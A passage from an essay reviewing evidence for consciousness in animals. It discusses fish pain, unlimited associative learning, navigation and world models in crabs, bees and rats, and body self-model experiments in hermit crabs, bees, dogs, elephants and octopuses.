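Many critics think the theory must be wrong because it implies that simple systems can be conscious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, even though it would do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. If we find that incredible, we have little reason to trust what the theory implies about jellyfish, because they can't give us reports to check it against.

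### The cortex and the dispute about fish pain

The biologists Brian Key, J. D. Rose and B. K. Diggles argue that fishes can't feel pain. They are among the sceptics who take the cortex to be essential. Rose set out the basic argument in 2002:

1. Reacting to harm is different from feeling pain.
2. In humans, awareness of sensations depends on the cerebral cortex.
3. Fishes have no cortex and nothing equivalent to one, so they can't feel pain or fear.

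Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, supports the first step with evidence from people whose spinal cords are completely severed. Their legs still pull away when something harmful touches a foot, though they feel nothing there. Rats also shake and lick a paw injected with an irritant, even after surgery has disconnected the forebrain. Morphine reduces these reactions in intact rats but not in rats that have had the surgery. Key infers that morphine normally works by changing what the forebrain does, and that the forebrain is where rats feel pain.

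Fish can still escape threats after losing the forebrain. Goldfish without one swim away from an electric shock as well as before, and other fish without one are just as hard to catch in a net. Fish without a forebrain can also learn to leave when a light warns them of a shock, though more slowly. Key concludes that circuits lower in the brain produce the escape automatically.

These experiments show that escaping a shock is weak evidence of pain, but they don't show that an intact fish feels nothing. A rat with a disconnected forebrain still licks its paw, and Key doesn't conclude from this that ordinary rats feel no pain. The forebrain also affects how well a fish learns from a shock. If Merker is right about the midbrain, even a fish without a forebrain might feel the shock.

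Other evidence is harder to explain as simple escape. Injured trout, goldfish and zebrafish rub the affected area or move in ways that protect it, and anaesthetics reduce this behaviour. Pike that have been hooked once can avoid artificial lures for up to a year. *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* reports that harmful stimuli can also impair a fish's attention, as expected if pain were distracting it.

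Key replies that we don't know where painkillers act in fish, so a change in behaviour needn't mean a change in feeling. He also points out that fish keep swimming normally against a current after losing part or all of the tail fin, whereas an animal in pain should rest the injury. This point is weaker, because a fish that stops swimming may be in more danger than one that uses a damaged fin.

Critics reply to the sceptics' second and third steps in two ways. Midbrain theorists deny that experience depends on the cortex. Others accept that the cortex is crucial in mammals but think different tissue could serve the same function. The main example is birds, which have no neocortex (the layered tissue that makes up most of the mammalian cortex) but have forebrains that evolved to support similar learning, memory and problem-solving.

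Key thinks birds have the circuits that pain requires, so his view requires a certain kind of circuit rather than a mammalian cortex. That makes it hard to rule out fishes just because they lack a cortex. Zacks and Jablonka cite evidence of layers, columns and feedback connections in the fish forebrain, and *Fish can show emotional fever* describes regions that correspond to the mammalian amygdala and hippocampus. Similar wiring might do different things, so this evidence doesn't show that fishes feel pain, but it does mean that the third step needs more support than a comparison of what brains look like.

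The dispute is less polarised than it can seem. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, found that 83 per cent of the 43 published responses to one of Key's articles took no firm position on whether fish feel pain. That seems reasonable, because the case for fish pain is good enough to take seriously but depends partly on whether a midbrain, or a forebrain unlike a mammal's, can produce feeling.

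If consciousness requires an actual cortex, crabs, insects and octopuses are not conscious. If it requires only a certain kind of circuit, we would need to know what that circuit does before we could look for it in a crab.

### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka try to identify conscious animals without waiting for researchers to agree on a theory of consciousness. Their idea comes from work on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree that anything with a boundary, a metabolism, growth, reproduction and a few other features is alive. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for one ability that could evolve only in systems with all these features. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on an open-ended variety of traits, as DNA does.

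Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call an ability of this kind a transition marker. If we find it in a living thing, we have evidence that a major evolutionary change, such as that from non-conscious to conscious life, is complete.

For consciousness, they start with eight features that they think most researchers would accept as sufficient together. These include broadcasting information through the brain, combining features into objects, attention, representing the world and the body, and distinguishing one's own actions from outside events. They don't claim that any of the eight is necessary, but they propose that one kind of learning requires all eight.

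In ordinary associative learning, an animal learns for example that a sound predicts food. Unlimited associative learning adds four main abilities. A rat is probably the safest example of an animal that has the whole package, and an imaginary experiment shows how the abilities could work together:

| Ability | What it means | The rat |
|---|---|---|
| Compound learning | Learning about a new combination of features | Food follows a tone and a light together, but neither alone, and the rat learns to expect food only after both |
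| Second-order conditioning | Using one learned association to build another | A smell predicts the tone and light, so the rat comes to expect food when it notices the smell |
| Trace conditioning | Learning across a gap in time | The rat makes this connection even if the smell disappears several seconds before the tone and light begin |
| Flexible revaluation | Quickly changing how one responds when something's value changes | The food later makes the rat ill, and the rat stops approaching when it notices the signals |

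To do all this, the rat has to combine a sound and a sight, remember a smell that is gone, and update what the food is worth. It also has to distinguish changes caused by its own movements from other changes. The marker therefore includes at least the minimal self-model that an efference copy provides, but nothing like reflection.

Experimenters have found the first three abilities in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, and rats will also work less for a food that has since made them ill. But Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested the abilities together. Their claim that these animals have all the abilities is a reasonable inference from separate results.

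The evidence for bees and fruit flies is similar but less complete. Both can learn about new visual combinations, and both can do second-order conditioning with smells. They also seem able to link a smell to an event that follows after a short gap, though it is hard to be sure that no smell lingers during the gap. Bees and flies might use one mechanism for sights and another for smells, neither of which supports the full set of learning abilities.

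Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute unlimited associative learning to most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They rely on learning experiments and on brain regions that seem to combine the senses, store memories and assign value. If their list is complete, consciousness probably evolved three times. But the list may be incomplete, because pond snails can do a simple form of second-order conditioning with tastes, and researchers have tested few other molluscs or worms thoroughly.

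The only arthropods that Birch and colleagues name are honeybees and fruit flies, so the case for shore crabs depends on experiments with crabs. Finding the marker in a crab would be evidence that it is conscious, but failing to find it wouldn't show that the crab is unconscious.

Newborn babies can't yet do everything in the table, but Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, hold that they are conscious. They argue that a baby already has the active brain organisation that evolved for this kind of learning, and just hasn't had time to build up the memories. This is a fair reply, but it makes the brain's organisation the criterion for consciousness, and learning only a sign of that organisation. We then need to know whether a bee's brain, which learns with very different structures, is organised in the right way.

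Higher-order theorists reject the marker at the start, because an animal could have all eight features without being aware of its own mental states.

*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) objects that nobody has shown that this kind of learning needs experience. One of its examples is an octopus that learned from electric shocks not to attack a red ball but kept approaching white ones. Ginsburg and Jablonka count this as evidence of compound learning, but a simple model in which signals travel only forwards can reproduce it. This is a good objection to relying on that experiment. It is weaker against the case for an animal that passes all four tests, because Ginsburg and Jablonka's argument depends on the combination.

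Birch and colleagues suggest testing the link in people. If they are right, people could use an image they report not seeing for simple learning, but not for any of the four more demanding kinds. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire found something similar with sounds and puffs of air to the eye. When a gap separated the sound from the puff, a procedure called trace conditioning, only people who noticed that the sound predicted the puff learned to blink in time. When the two overlapped, people learned whether or not they noticed. However, everyone could hear the sound, so the experiment links trace conditioning to awareness of a pattern, which is more than experiencing a sound.

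Chittka and colleagues say that associative learning, "at least in its basic form", falls well short of showing consciousness. They are right about the basic form, since even headless cockroaches can learn to stop trying to escape something harmful. Ginsburg and Jablonka agree that simple learning isn't enough, so the disagreement is about whether the full set of abilities behind open-ended learning is. Chittka and colleagues don't treat trace conditioning or the combining of features as proof either. They would rather add up evidence from many abilities, including attention, prediction and flexible use of memory, ideally all in the same species.

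## Do crabs, insects and rats have models of the world?

Researchers can test fairly directly whether an animal uses a world model, because an animal that has one can act on things it can't currently sense. The most inclusive of the three positions requires such a model, so we need to know whether crabs and bees have one.

Mechanisms simpler than a world model can produce much of the same behaviour. An animal might find food by following a smell as it gets stronger, by repeating a series of turns, or by moving until the view matches one it remembers. Experimenters therefore move the animal, hide its goal or change its starting point, and see whether it still reaches the goal.

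### How fiddler crabs find their burrows

Fiddler crabs feed on open mud, mostly within a metre or two of their burrows. Their eyes are so close to the ground that they can't see the entrance from more than about 15 centimetres away, but a frightened crab still runs straight back to it. It uses path integration, which means that it keeps a running total of its own movements. If each movement **d** has a length and a direction, the way home is

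**h** = −(**d**₁ + **d**₂ + … + **d**ₙ)

A crab that has walked 30 centimetres east and then 40 centimetres north has to run 50 centimetres roughly south-west to return straight to its starting point, even if it has never taken that route before.

The news report *Calculating Crabs Cope with Hills* describes how Michael Walls and John Layne tested this. They waited for a crab to walk at least 30 centimetres from home and step onto a mud-covered plastic square. They slowly pulled the square to a new place with a fishing line, then startled the crab. The crabs ran the distance and direction that would have taken them home if they had not been moved, then stopped. A crab following a smell or heading for a landmark beside the burrow would have gone to the real burrow.

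The crabs seem to measure distance by their own steps. Scientific American reports that crabs that slipped on a plastic sheet while running home stopped short of the burrow, and the more they slipped, the farther away they stopped. Their sense of direction also relies on internal signals. In *Mechanisms of homing in the fiddler crab Uca rapax. 2* (2003), experimenters turned feeding crabs on a disk. The crabs tried to turn back, but if one ended up facing a new direction, its run home was off by the same angle. The crabs could be using sensors in their legs or internal copies of the commands sent to their legs (efference copies), but the experiments didn't establish which.

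A running total also accumulates errors. *Spatiotemporal structure of foraging and path integration errors by fiddler crabs* (2024) reports that crabs on 70 trips in a laboratory misjudged the direction of home by up to about 55 degrees. The errors were larger after longer trips and wider arcs around the burrow, and their direction depended partly on which way the crab had been turning. Desert ants, hamsters and humans make similar errors.

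So a fiddler crab stores information about a place it can't see, but perhaps only one place. Walls and Layne also moved crabs behind an inflatable hill. The crabs ran farther by exactly the amount needed to allow for the slope, which surprised Layne. But when the burrow's expected position fell on the side of the hill, they stopped and searched there, on slopes of 40 to 50 degrees, although they had dug their burrows on flat ground. Layne said the crabs have only their stored direction and distance.

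Crabs of at least some species also use their eyes at the end of the run home. Murakami, Tomaru and Gunji (2017), in *Interaction between path integration and visual orientation during the homing run*, covered burrows with a sheet that had a fake entrance, and slid the sheet along while the crab was out feeding. In 35 usable trials, crabs ran to the fake entrance 21 times and to the hidden real one 14 times. They accepted the fake only when it was within about 5 centimetres of the real one, and they set off towards the real one before turning to the fake. The crab's stored estimate of the burrow's position apparently determines whether it goes by what it sees.

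### Guarding a burrow from a distance

Fiddler crabs also have to stop other crabs from stealing their burrows while they are out. In *Burrow surveillance in fiddler crabs II*, Hemmi and Zeil (2003) pulled small dummy crabs across the mud. The owners reacted according to how close the dummy was to the burrow, whichever direction it came from, although they usually couldn't see the burrow.

This looks like a hard problem. Suppose the crab is a distance *b* from its burrow and *i* from the intruder, and the angle between the two directions is α. The distance *x* from the intruder to the burrow is then given by

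*x*² = *b*² + *i*² − 2*bi* cos α

If the burrow is 20 centimetres away and the intruder is 30 centimetres away in the same direction, the intruder is 10 centimetres from the burrow. If the intruder is still 30 centimetres away but 60 degrees to one side, it is about 26 centimetres from the burrow and much less of a threat.

Hemmi and Zeil think the crab doesn't need this calculation. On flat mud, nearer objects appear lower in the crab's view, and a feeding crab keeps the same side of its body pointing roughly at its burrow. So when the crab is a given distance from home, each position in its view corresponds to a particular distance from the burrow. A single neuron could act as an alarm if it responded more strongly to small objects at positions closer to the burrow. The crab would need a few such neurons, each suited to a different distance from home, and its running total could select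 the right one.

Hemmi and Zeil proposed these neurons to explain the behaviour but didn't record from them. If they are right, the crab still has a world model in a minimal sense, because it combines a remembered location with what it sees. But the model works for only one task, and the crab may have no general representation of where things are in relation to each other.

### Crabs in mazes and far from home

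The best evidence on whether shore crabs have a model of the world comes from a maze experiment. In *Maze learning and memory in a decapod crustacean*, Davies, Gagen and colleagues (2019) tested 12 crabs once a week for four weeks. The correct route was about two metres long, with five turns and three dead ends, and led to a crushed mussel. Two weeks after the last trial, they cleaned the maze with alcohol, tested the same crabs in it without food, and compared them with 12 crabs that had never been in the maze.

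| | Average time to reach the end | Typical (median) number of wrong turns |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, with food | 435 seconds | 3.5 |
| Week 4, with food | 68 seconds | 1 |
| Week 6, without food | 276 seconds | Higher than in week 4 |
| Untrained crabs, without food | 2,321 seconds | Not reported |

All the trained crabs reached the end within eight minutes on the last test. Five of the untrained crabs hadn't reached it after an hour, and the average includes each of their times as one hour.

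The trained crabs had learned something, but not necessarily a map. Some made no wrong turns from the third week on, so they were not just following one wall, which would have led to one or two wrong turns every time. But they could have memorised a sequence: turn right, pass two openings, turn left twice, then turn right twice. Starting them somewhere else would have tested this, because a crab that knew only the sequence would have been lost, but every trial started from the same place.

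The comparison with untrained crabs is also weaker than it looks, because those crabs had never been in the maze and some may have been slow to explore a strange place. Davies and colleagues doubt that growing familiarity explains the learning, because the crabs that sped up most weren't generally the ones that reduced their wrong turns most. A third group that had spent the four weeks in a differently shaped maze would have been a better check.

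Land hermit crabs are less likely to be following a fixed series of turns. In *Evidence of long-term allocentric spatial memory in the Terrestrial Hermit Crab*, Vargas-Vargas, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2023) buried a tray of peanut butter in one quarter of a sandy arena containing four different objects. They trained 26 crabs from several starting points and then took the food away. In tests over the following week, the crabs spent more time in the quarter where the food had been than elsewhere, although in one of the four tests the difference could have been due to chance.

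The typical crab took 19 seconds to reach the spot when food was there and 39.5 seconds once it was gone, so smell clearly helped during training. Every test without food began in the corner opposite that spot, so a crab might have remembered only that it had to cross the arena from there. It could also have headed for one particular object.

Only some decapods find their way over longer distances. *Giant Robber Crabs Monitored from Space* reports that robber crabs, which live on land, failed to return after experimenters moved them out of the area they knew. They could still make loops of about a kilometre from the release point and back, which path integration might explain.

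In 2003 Larry Boles and Kenneth Lohmann carried spiny lobsters 12 to 37 kilometres in covered containers, and the lobsters set off roughly towards where they had been caught. When the experimenters imitated the magnetic field of a place farther north, the lobsters headed south. A lobster could do this by comparing the local field with the field at home and moving to reduce the difference, without representing anything between the two places.

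### Shapes and maps in bees

In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues trained bumblebees in the dark to tell cubes from balls by touch. One shape came with sugar water and the other with a bitter solution. The bees then saw the same shapes in the light, under a cover that kept them from touching the shapes, and spent more time at the one that had come with sugar water. Bees that had learned by sight could also choose correctly by touch.

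A bee that had stored only how a cube feels wouldn't know which shape to approach by sight, so some information must carry over from one sense to the other. That information might represent the whole shape or just one feature, such as whether it has corners.

Bees also use what they have learned to look for things that are hard to see. Chittka and colleagues describe honeybees that couldn't learn to tell two camouflaged shapes apart until they had practised with the same shapes in plain view. In another experiment, a robotic spider briefly trapped bumblebees on some flowers. Afterwards the bees inspected and rejected many safe flowers, as if they had "hallucinated" a spider. The first result suggests a bee stores what a target looks like and uses this to search for it. The second is weaker evidence, because a bee that had become more cautious would also reject safe flowers.

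The longest dispute is about whether honeybees have a cognitive map, which would let them work out a new route between places they know. In 1986 James Gould caught bees that were leaving the hive for a familiar feeding site and released them somewhere else. They flew towards the feeding site, apparently by a route they had never used. But in 1991 Fred Dyer found that bees could do this only from a place where they could see landmarks they knew from their usual flights, so they could have steered by those landmarks without a map.

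In 2005 Randolf Menzel and colleagues used radar to track bees that they had moved. The bees first flew the course that would have been right if nobody had moved them, much as a fiddler crab does. They then searched for a while before flying straight home, some by way of the feeding site. Sceptics replied that bees learn what the skyline looks like from around the hive and can get home by moving so that the view becomes more like the one they remember.

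In 2014 James Cheeseman, Menzel and others used an anaesthetic to shift bees' internal clocks, which made the bees misjudge direction from the sun, but they still got home. Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that the skyline could also explain this.

An experiment from 2023 is harder to explain in that way. A returning honeybee tells others the direction and distance of food from the hive by dancing. Zhengwei Wang, Menzel and others caught bees that had followed a dance and released them elsewhere. The bees first flew the course the dance had indicated, but their later searches tended towards the real location of the food. They had learned about the food only from the dance, so they weren't returning to a remembered view of it. This makes it more likely that bees have some kind of map, although these bees knew the area and landmarks could have influenced where they searched.

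This dispute has limited bearing on consciousness. A bee that knew only that the hive was far away and to the left would already meet the spatial part of Klein and Barron's requirement, even if it had no map of how distant places relate to each other.

### Dragonflies and jumping spiders

Dragonflies catch other insects in the air, so they do better if they aim at where the prey will be. Klein and Barron cite neurons in a dragonfly's visual system that become more sensitive just ahead of a small moving target. In 2017, Steven Wiederman and colleagues found that this sensitive region keeps moving forward if the target briefly disappears. In 2015, Matteo Mischiati and colleagues filmed dragonflies hunting and found that they turned their heads to keep the prey in view without waiting for its image to drift. This suggests that they predict both the prey's movement and the effect of their own.

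That is a model of the world, but it predicts only a fraction of a second ahead. The neurons' behaviour might require only that each motion detector makes the next one along more sensitive, so that sensitivity increases ahead of the target. The model also includes only one predicted path, with no comparison between possible actions.

Some jumping spiders appear to choose a route before they set off. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species that hunt other spiders. Each spider started on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, one with prey in it. To reach the prey without crossing water, it had to climb down and choose between two roundabout walkways. It couldn't see the prey from below, and sometimes had to pass the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose correctly more often than not.

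Unless the experimenters missed a cue, the spider can't have been following a smell or moving towards prey it could see, so it must have remembered something from the top of the tower. But it might have needed to remember only where the right walkway began, and it might have found that place without imagining and comparing routes. In 1999 Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied where a jumping spider looks before it starts a detour. They suggested that it follows horizontal lines with its eyes and turns back when a line ends, which would make it look mostly at the complete route.

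### Octopuses away from the den

Many octopuses hunt over a large area and return to the same den. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they can head directly home after an experimenter moves them. Path integration can't explain this, because an octopus that relied on it alone would make the same mistake as a displaced fiddler crab. The octopus must recognise something about where it is. It could have a map, or it could see a familiar rock and remember which way to go from there.

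Octopuses also seem to avoid places where they have recently hunted. They may remember where they have been, but in the sea it is hard to rule out simpler cues, such as traces of their own scent or a shortage of prey.

Laboratory work gives better evidence of memory for places. In 2000 Jean Boal and colleagues trained octopuses to find the one open burrow among six possible locations. The octopuses remembered its location for a week and could learn a new one when the experimenters moved it. As with the hermit crabs, they might have managed this just by remembering a nearby landmark.

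When octopuses attack hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones, they approach from different angles and change tactics, apparently looking for a way to avoid being stung. This shows flexibility, but the octopus is using trial and error. It would need a richer model to predict which approach would hurt.

### Routes that rats haven't taken

Rats provide the best evidence that an animal can represent options before acting on them. Tolman thought they learned a map of a maze in addition to a series of turns. In 1946 he and two colleagues blocked the path rats had learned to take to food and gave them 18 others. The rats most often chose a path that led close to where the food had been. However, a lamp hung near the food, so they might have been heading for the light.

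In the early 1980s Richard Morris developed a better test, in which rats swim in cloudy water to a platform just below the surface. After training, they can swim fairly directly to the platform from a new starting point, using objects around the room as landmarks. A rat could do some of this by matching what it sees to remembered views, as the sceptics think bees do.

Recordings from the hippocampus are harder to explain in this way. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. They draw on both sight and the rat's own movements, and many keep working in the dark. In replay, which often happens when a rat stops to rest or eat, its place cells fire in the order they would along a route, but much faster.

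Anoopum Gupta and colleagues recorded replay in rats that could run two different loops of a maze. The cells replayed both the loop in current use and the other loop when the rat hadn't run it for more than ten minutes, so replay didn't just repeat what the rat had been doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the activity also traced possible routes that the rat had never taken. The brain couldn't produce these from a recording of past journeys unless it had some way to put the parts together.

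Place cells also fire in order while a rat is moving or deciding where to go. In these theta sequences, which occur several times a second, cells for places near the rat fire first, followed by cells for places farther ahead. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from rats that had paused at a choice point, as Tolman had seen his rats do. Cells for places along one path fired in order, then cells for places along the other. In 2015 Andrew Wikenheiser and Redish found that the sequences reached farther ahead when a rat was going to a more distant goal.

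Sequences like these could arise without planning. As a rat runs through a maze, the connections between cells for neighbouring places may get stronger, and activity could then spread forwards along those connections. This doesn't easily explain why the sequences depend on the rat's goal.

Rats also seem to need some of this activity to choose well. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the brief bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay happens. The rats became worse at choices that depended on remembering where they had just been, but not at an easier part of the same task. The experiment shows that the bursts matter for memory and choice, but it doesn't show that rats use them to imagine the future.

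Even a very good model of this kind doesn't show that a rat is conscious. A lot of replay happens in deep sleep, and people woken from deep sleep often report no experience. So part of a world model can probably run without experience. Klein and Barron could reply that a model matters only while the animal is using it to evaluate possible actions. That seems reasonable, but then we need evidence of how the animal uses a map or a replayed route, as well as evidence that it has one.

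### How the animals compare

| | Holding information about absent things | Combining senses | Finding new routes | Simulating options before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crabs | Yes, the position of the burrow | Yes, their own movements and sight | Yes, but perhaps only straight home | No known test |
| Shore crabs | Yes, a maze after two weeks | Little evidence | No known test in a maze | No known test |
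| Bees | Yes | Yes, touch and sight | Probably, but disputed | No clear evidence |
| Jumping spiders | Yes, the way to hidden prey | Not tested in the detour experiments | Yes, if they can first see the route | Possibly, but scanning rules may be enough |
| Octopuses | Yes, the location of a den | Little evidence | Probably, after displacement | No clear evidence |
| Rats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good evidence from brain recordings |

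The last column is the hardest to compare because the evidence for rats comes from recording many place cells at once. We have no similar way to decode a route from the brain activity of a crab or an octopus, so we can't tell whether these animals mentally go through their options. The difference between rats and the other animals might therefore be partly due to the limits of our methods.

Fiddler crabs look like promising candidates for consciousness under the most inclusive position. They combine a remembered place with what they see, and they react to an intruder according to the threat it poses to something they need. We don't yet know whether hunger, danger and the value of the burrow all feed into the same system, as Klein and Barron require, or whether each controls a separate response.

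A simpler experiment with shore crabs would help. After training them in the maze, researchers could start them from a new place or open a short cut to the mussel. A crab that had memorised a list of turns would go wrong from the new starting place, while one that knew where the mussel was might take the short cut.

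## Which animals have a self-model? Bodies, mirrors and certainty

Someone watching a shore crab squeeze under a rock might not be able to tell whether it is using a body model or just pushing until the rock stops it.

Experiments on self-models are mostly designed to distinguish between explanations like these. Theorists who think experience requires a self-model disagree about which kind it requires, so we also need to know which kind an animal has.

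### Three levels that don't form a ladder

Khvatov (2026), in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What the animal does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bodily representation | Takes its body into account while it moves | A crab shifts its legs to keep its balance |
| Anticipatory regulation of body and action | Relates a fact about itself to an obstacle before it commits itself | A crab turns away from a gap that is narrower than its shell |
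| Reflective self-representation | Thinks about, describes or judges itself | A person wonders whether she has become too cautious |

The first level is probably very common, but it is hard to tell apart from ordinary control of movement. Khvatov therefore thinks research on animals should concentrate on the second level. He looks for behaviour that depends on how a property of the animal, such as its width, compares with something in its surroundings. The behaviour should appear before the animal fails and carry over to new situations. A rat that inspects several holes but tries to enter only the one it can fit through provides better evidence than one that gets stuck and backs out. Khvatov thinks non-human animals have at most precursors of the third level.

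He proposes that self-models consist of partly separate modules, and he doesn't think the levels form an evolutionary ladder. There might be modules for body size, body weight, control over events, visible appearance, and signals such as the animal's own smell or voice. An animal might then know how wide it is but not how heavy it is, or recognise its own smell but not its own face. Which modules a species has would depend on its senses, its body and the problems it faces.

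Some results fit the idea of separate modules. Dogs, rats, hooded crows and Asian elephants have all passed tests that involve their bodies, but according to *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas*, only the elephants have also shown signs of recognising themselves in a mirror. Such differences are a good reason not to rank species by a single test, but they don't prove that the modules exist, because the tests also differ in the eyesight, patience and interest they require.

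### Fitting through gaps

Hermit crabs are useful for studying body models because their outline changes whenever they move into a new shell. In *Hermit crabs perceive the extent of their virtual bodies*, Sonoda, Asakura and colleagues (2012) had 72 land hermit crabs walk down a corridor with partitions sticking out from alternate sides. The gaps were 0 to 20 millimetres wider than the length of each crab's shell. The crabs turned their bodies more at the corners when the gaps were narrower.

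Half of the crabs had a plastic plate, 15 millimetres square, glued to the right rear of the shell. Many staggered or fell over at first, but all could walk within ten minutes. In gaps of the same size, they turned more than crabs without a plate. The plate sometimes hit a partition on right turns, so they might have been reacting to touch, but they also turned more on left turns, when it never did. They turned less when the gap was 20 millimetres wider than the shell, so the plate wasn't just making them walk crookedly.

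Sonoda and colleagues conclude that the crabs treated the extended shell as part of their own bodies. That could be right, but a crab that had bumped into something on a right turn might have become more careful at every narrow corner. The plate also changed the shell's balance, and no group carried the same weight without the extra width. The crabs adjusted to the plate within minutes, but it is less clear that they did so by updating an estimate of their size. Shore crabs have to adjust to a smaller change in size, because they grow suddenly each time they moult.

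Krieger, Hörnig and Laidre (2020), in *Shells as ‘extended architecture’*, put each of 320 hermit crabs, wearing a 3D-printed shell, in a box with a second shell in the corner. For half of the crabs, the exit was too small for the shell they were wearing but large enough for the second one, a kind that hermit crabs normally like less. In three of the four experiments, these crabs were more likely to switch shells than crabs with a larger exit.

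This looks like planning, but it could also be trial and error. The crabs had up to 20 hours, so a crab that kept failing to get out might have tried the other shell without comparing either one to the exit. The crabs with a larger exit all left within five minutes, so they had less reason to try the second shell.

Bumblebees vary a lot in size within a colony, so experimenters can see whether bees of different sizes treat the same gap differently. In *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020) let bees get used to flying through a tunnel, then occasionally blocked it with a wall that had a gap between 20 and 60 millimetres wide. The bees' wingspans ranged from about 18 to 33 millimetres. The researchers removed the wall after each flight so that the bees wouldn't get used to it.

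In about 400 flights, the bees first flew from side to side in front of the gap, and did this for longer when it was narrow. They then turned their bodies to fit, and flew completely sideways through the narrowest gaps. A bee's body is much shorter than its wingspan, so it can fit through a narrower gap sideways. How far the bees turned depended on the width of the gap relative to their own wingspans, much as people turn their shoulders in a doorway. When the gap was as wide as the wingspan, their wings still hit the edges in about 40 per cent of flights.

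It seems natural to conclude that a bee knows its own size. But Ravi and colleagues say that the behaviour doesn't require an internal model of the body, and they suggest how a bee could manage without one. Flying sideways past the gap gives the bee information about its width:

width of gap = sideways speed × time taken to cross it

Suppose experience has calibrated the bee's sense of speed in wingspans per second. If it flies at 2 wingspans per second and takes 0.6 seconds to get from one side of the gap to the other, the gap is 1.2 wingspans wide. Because this width is already in wingspans, the bee doesn't have to look up its own wingspan and compare the two. *Information Is Where You Find It* gives a similar account of people, who can see an opening's width as a multiple of their own eye height. If they put on a backpack, they may have to recalibrate.

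The calibration still has to contain some information about the bee's body. Whether we call it a body model depends partly on how widely the bee can use it. If the same bee also chose the right hole to walk through without practice, that would suggest a more general representation of its size.

Fruit flies show how an insect might acquire this information. A walking fly that reaches a gap tries to climb across if the gap is narrow enough, and turns away if it is much too wide. Adult flies differ in size depending on what they ate as larvae, so they can't inherit knowledge of which gaps they can cross. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Memory research* (2019) describes how Tammo Krause and Laura Spindler found that flies learn this by walking around in the light. As a fly walks, the images of nearby things shift across its eyes, and they shift more with each step if its legs are longer.

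Flies raised in the dark often tried to cross gaps far too wide for them. When the experimenters reduced how much the view shifted as flies walked, the flies made fewer attempts, as if their bodies were smaller than they were. Flies that spent three days in the light and then 21 days in the dark still behaved as they had at three days old. *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion* adds that newly hatched flies act as if they were very large, and that they don't need to practise climbing to correct this.

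A fly trained with the reduced shift acts as though its legs were shorter than they are. This is hard to explain unless its brain represents its reach and can get it wrong. I would count that representation as a body model, though it may contain little more than one number.

 A bicycle computer also stores the size of its own wheel, however, and nobody thinks it feels anything.

### The body as an obstacle

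If you ask a small child to hand you the blanket she is sitting on, she may tug at it without getting off. Children usually start to solve this problem between 18 and 24 months, at about the age they start to recognise themselves in mirrors.

Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, adapted the test for 12 Asian elephants. An elephant had to walk onto a rubber mat, pick up a stick and pass it to a person in front. When a rope tied the stick to the mat, the elephant couldn't pass it without first getting off. Each elephant had 48 trials in each condition:

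| Condition | Average number of trials in which the elephant got off the mat |
|---|---|
| Stick tied to the mat | 42.3 |
| Stick not tied to the mat | 3.3 |
| Person tugs the mat while the elephant passes a stick sideways | 12.1 |

The second condition shows that the elephants weren't getting off out of habit, and the third shows that a tug underfoot usually wasn't enough to make them move. Six of the 12 succeeded on their first trial. But the elephants might have understood only that something was holding the stick down, not that it was their own bodies. Testing this would have required an object too heavy for an elephant to move, and Dale and Plotnik couldn't find a suitable one.

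Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, asked 32 dogs standing on a mat to pass a toy to their owners. Sometimes the toy was attached to the mat and sometimes to the ground, where getting off the mat wouldn't help. On the first trial, 27 dogs left the mat when the toy was attached to it, and 14 when the toy was attached to the ground. They were also more likely to take the toy with them when it was attached to the mat, as if they were still trying to deliver it. When an experimenter tugged the mat, only 5 of 49 dogs left it.

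A dog could do this with a fairly simple rule. When the toy is attached to the mat, pulling the toy also lifts the mat under the dog's paws. The two don't happen together in the other conditions, and a pet dog has probably had years of practice tugging blankets it was standing on. Every dog also tried to lift the toy before solving the problem. Khvatov treats correction after this kind of feedback as suggestive, and would see stronger evidence in an animal that moved out of the way before it pulled.

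Dogs also seem to take their size into account. *Body size awareness matters when dogs decide whether to detour an obstacle* reports that dogs approach an opening more slowly if it is too small for them, even when there is no other opening. Together with the mat experiment, this makes it likely that dogs have a useful body model, although neither result shows that dogs think about their bodies.

### False arms and tails

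In the rubber hand illusion, a person's real hand is hidden and a rubber hand is visible. An experimenter strokes both at the same time. After a while, most people feel as if the rubber hand were their own, and they react if someone threatens it. The illusion is weaker or absent if the strokes are out of time.

*Body ownership* (Cadete and Longo, 2025) describes a version of the rubber hand illusion for octopuses, by Sumire Kawashima and Yuzuru Ikeda. The experimenters placed a realistic fake arm above one of the octopus's own arms, stroked both, then pinched the fake one with tweezers. When they had stroked both arms at the same time and in corresponding places, the octopus pulled back its real arm in 79 per cent of trials, changed colour in 47 per cent and fled in 25 per cent. It pulled back its arm in at most 10 per cent of trials in each of the three control conditions: strokes that were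 out of time, no strokes at all, and a real arm that was bent while the fake one was straight.

These are large differences, but the experimenters tested only six octopuses, according to Green Prophet's *Octopus falls for the rubber arm trick* (2025). The octopuses might also have learned to expect a touch on the real arm whenever they saw one on the fake arm. The bent-arm control makes this less likely, because a learned expectation shouldn't depend much on whether the arms' postures match.

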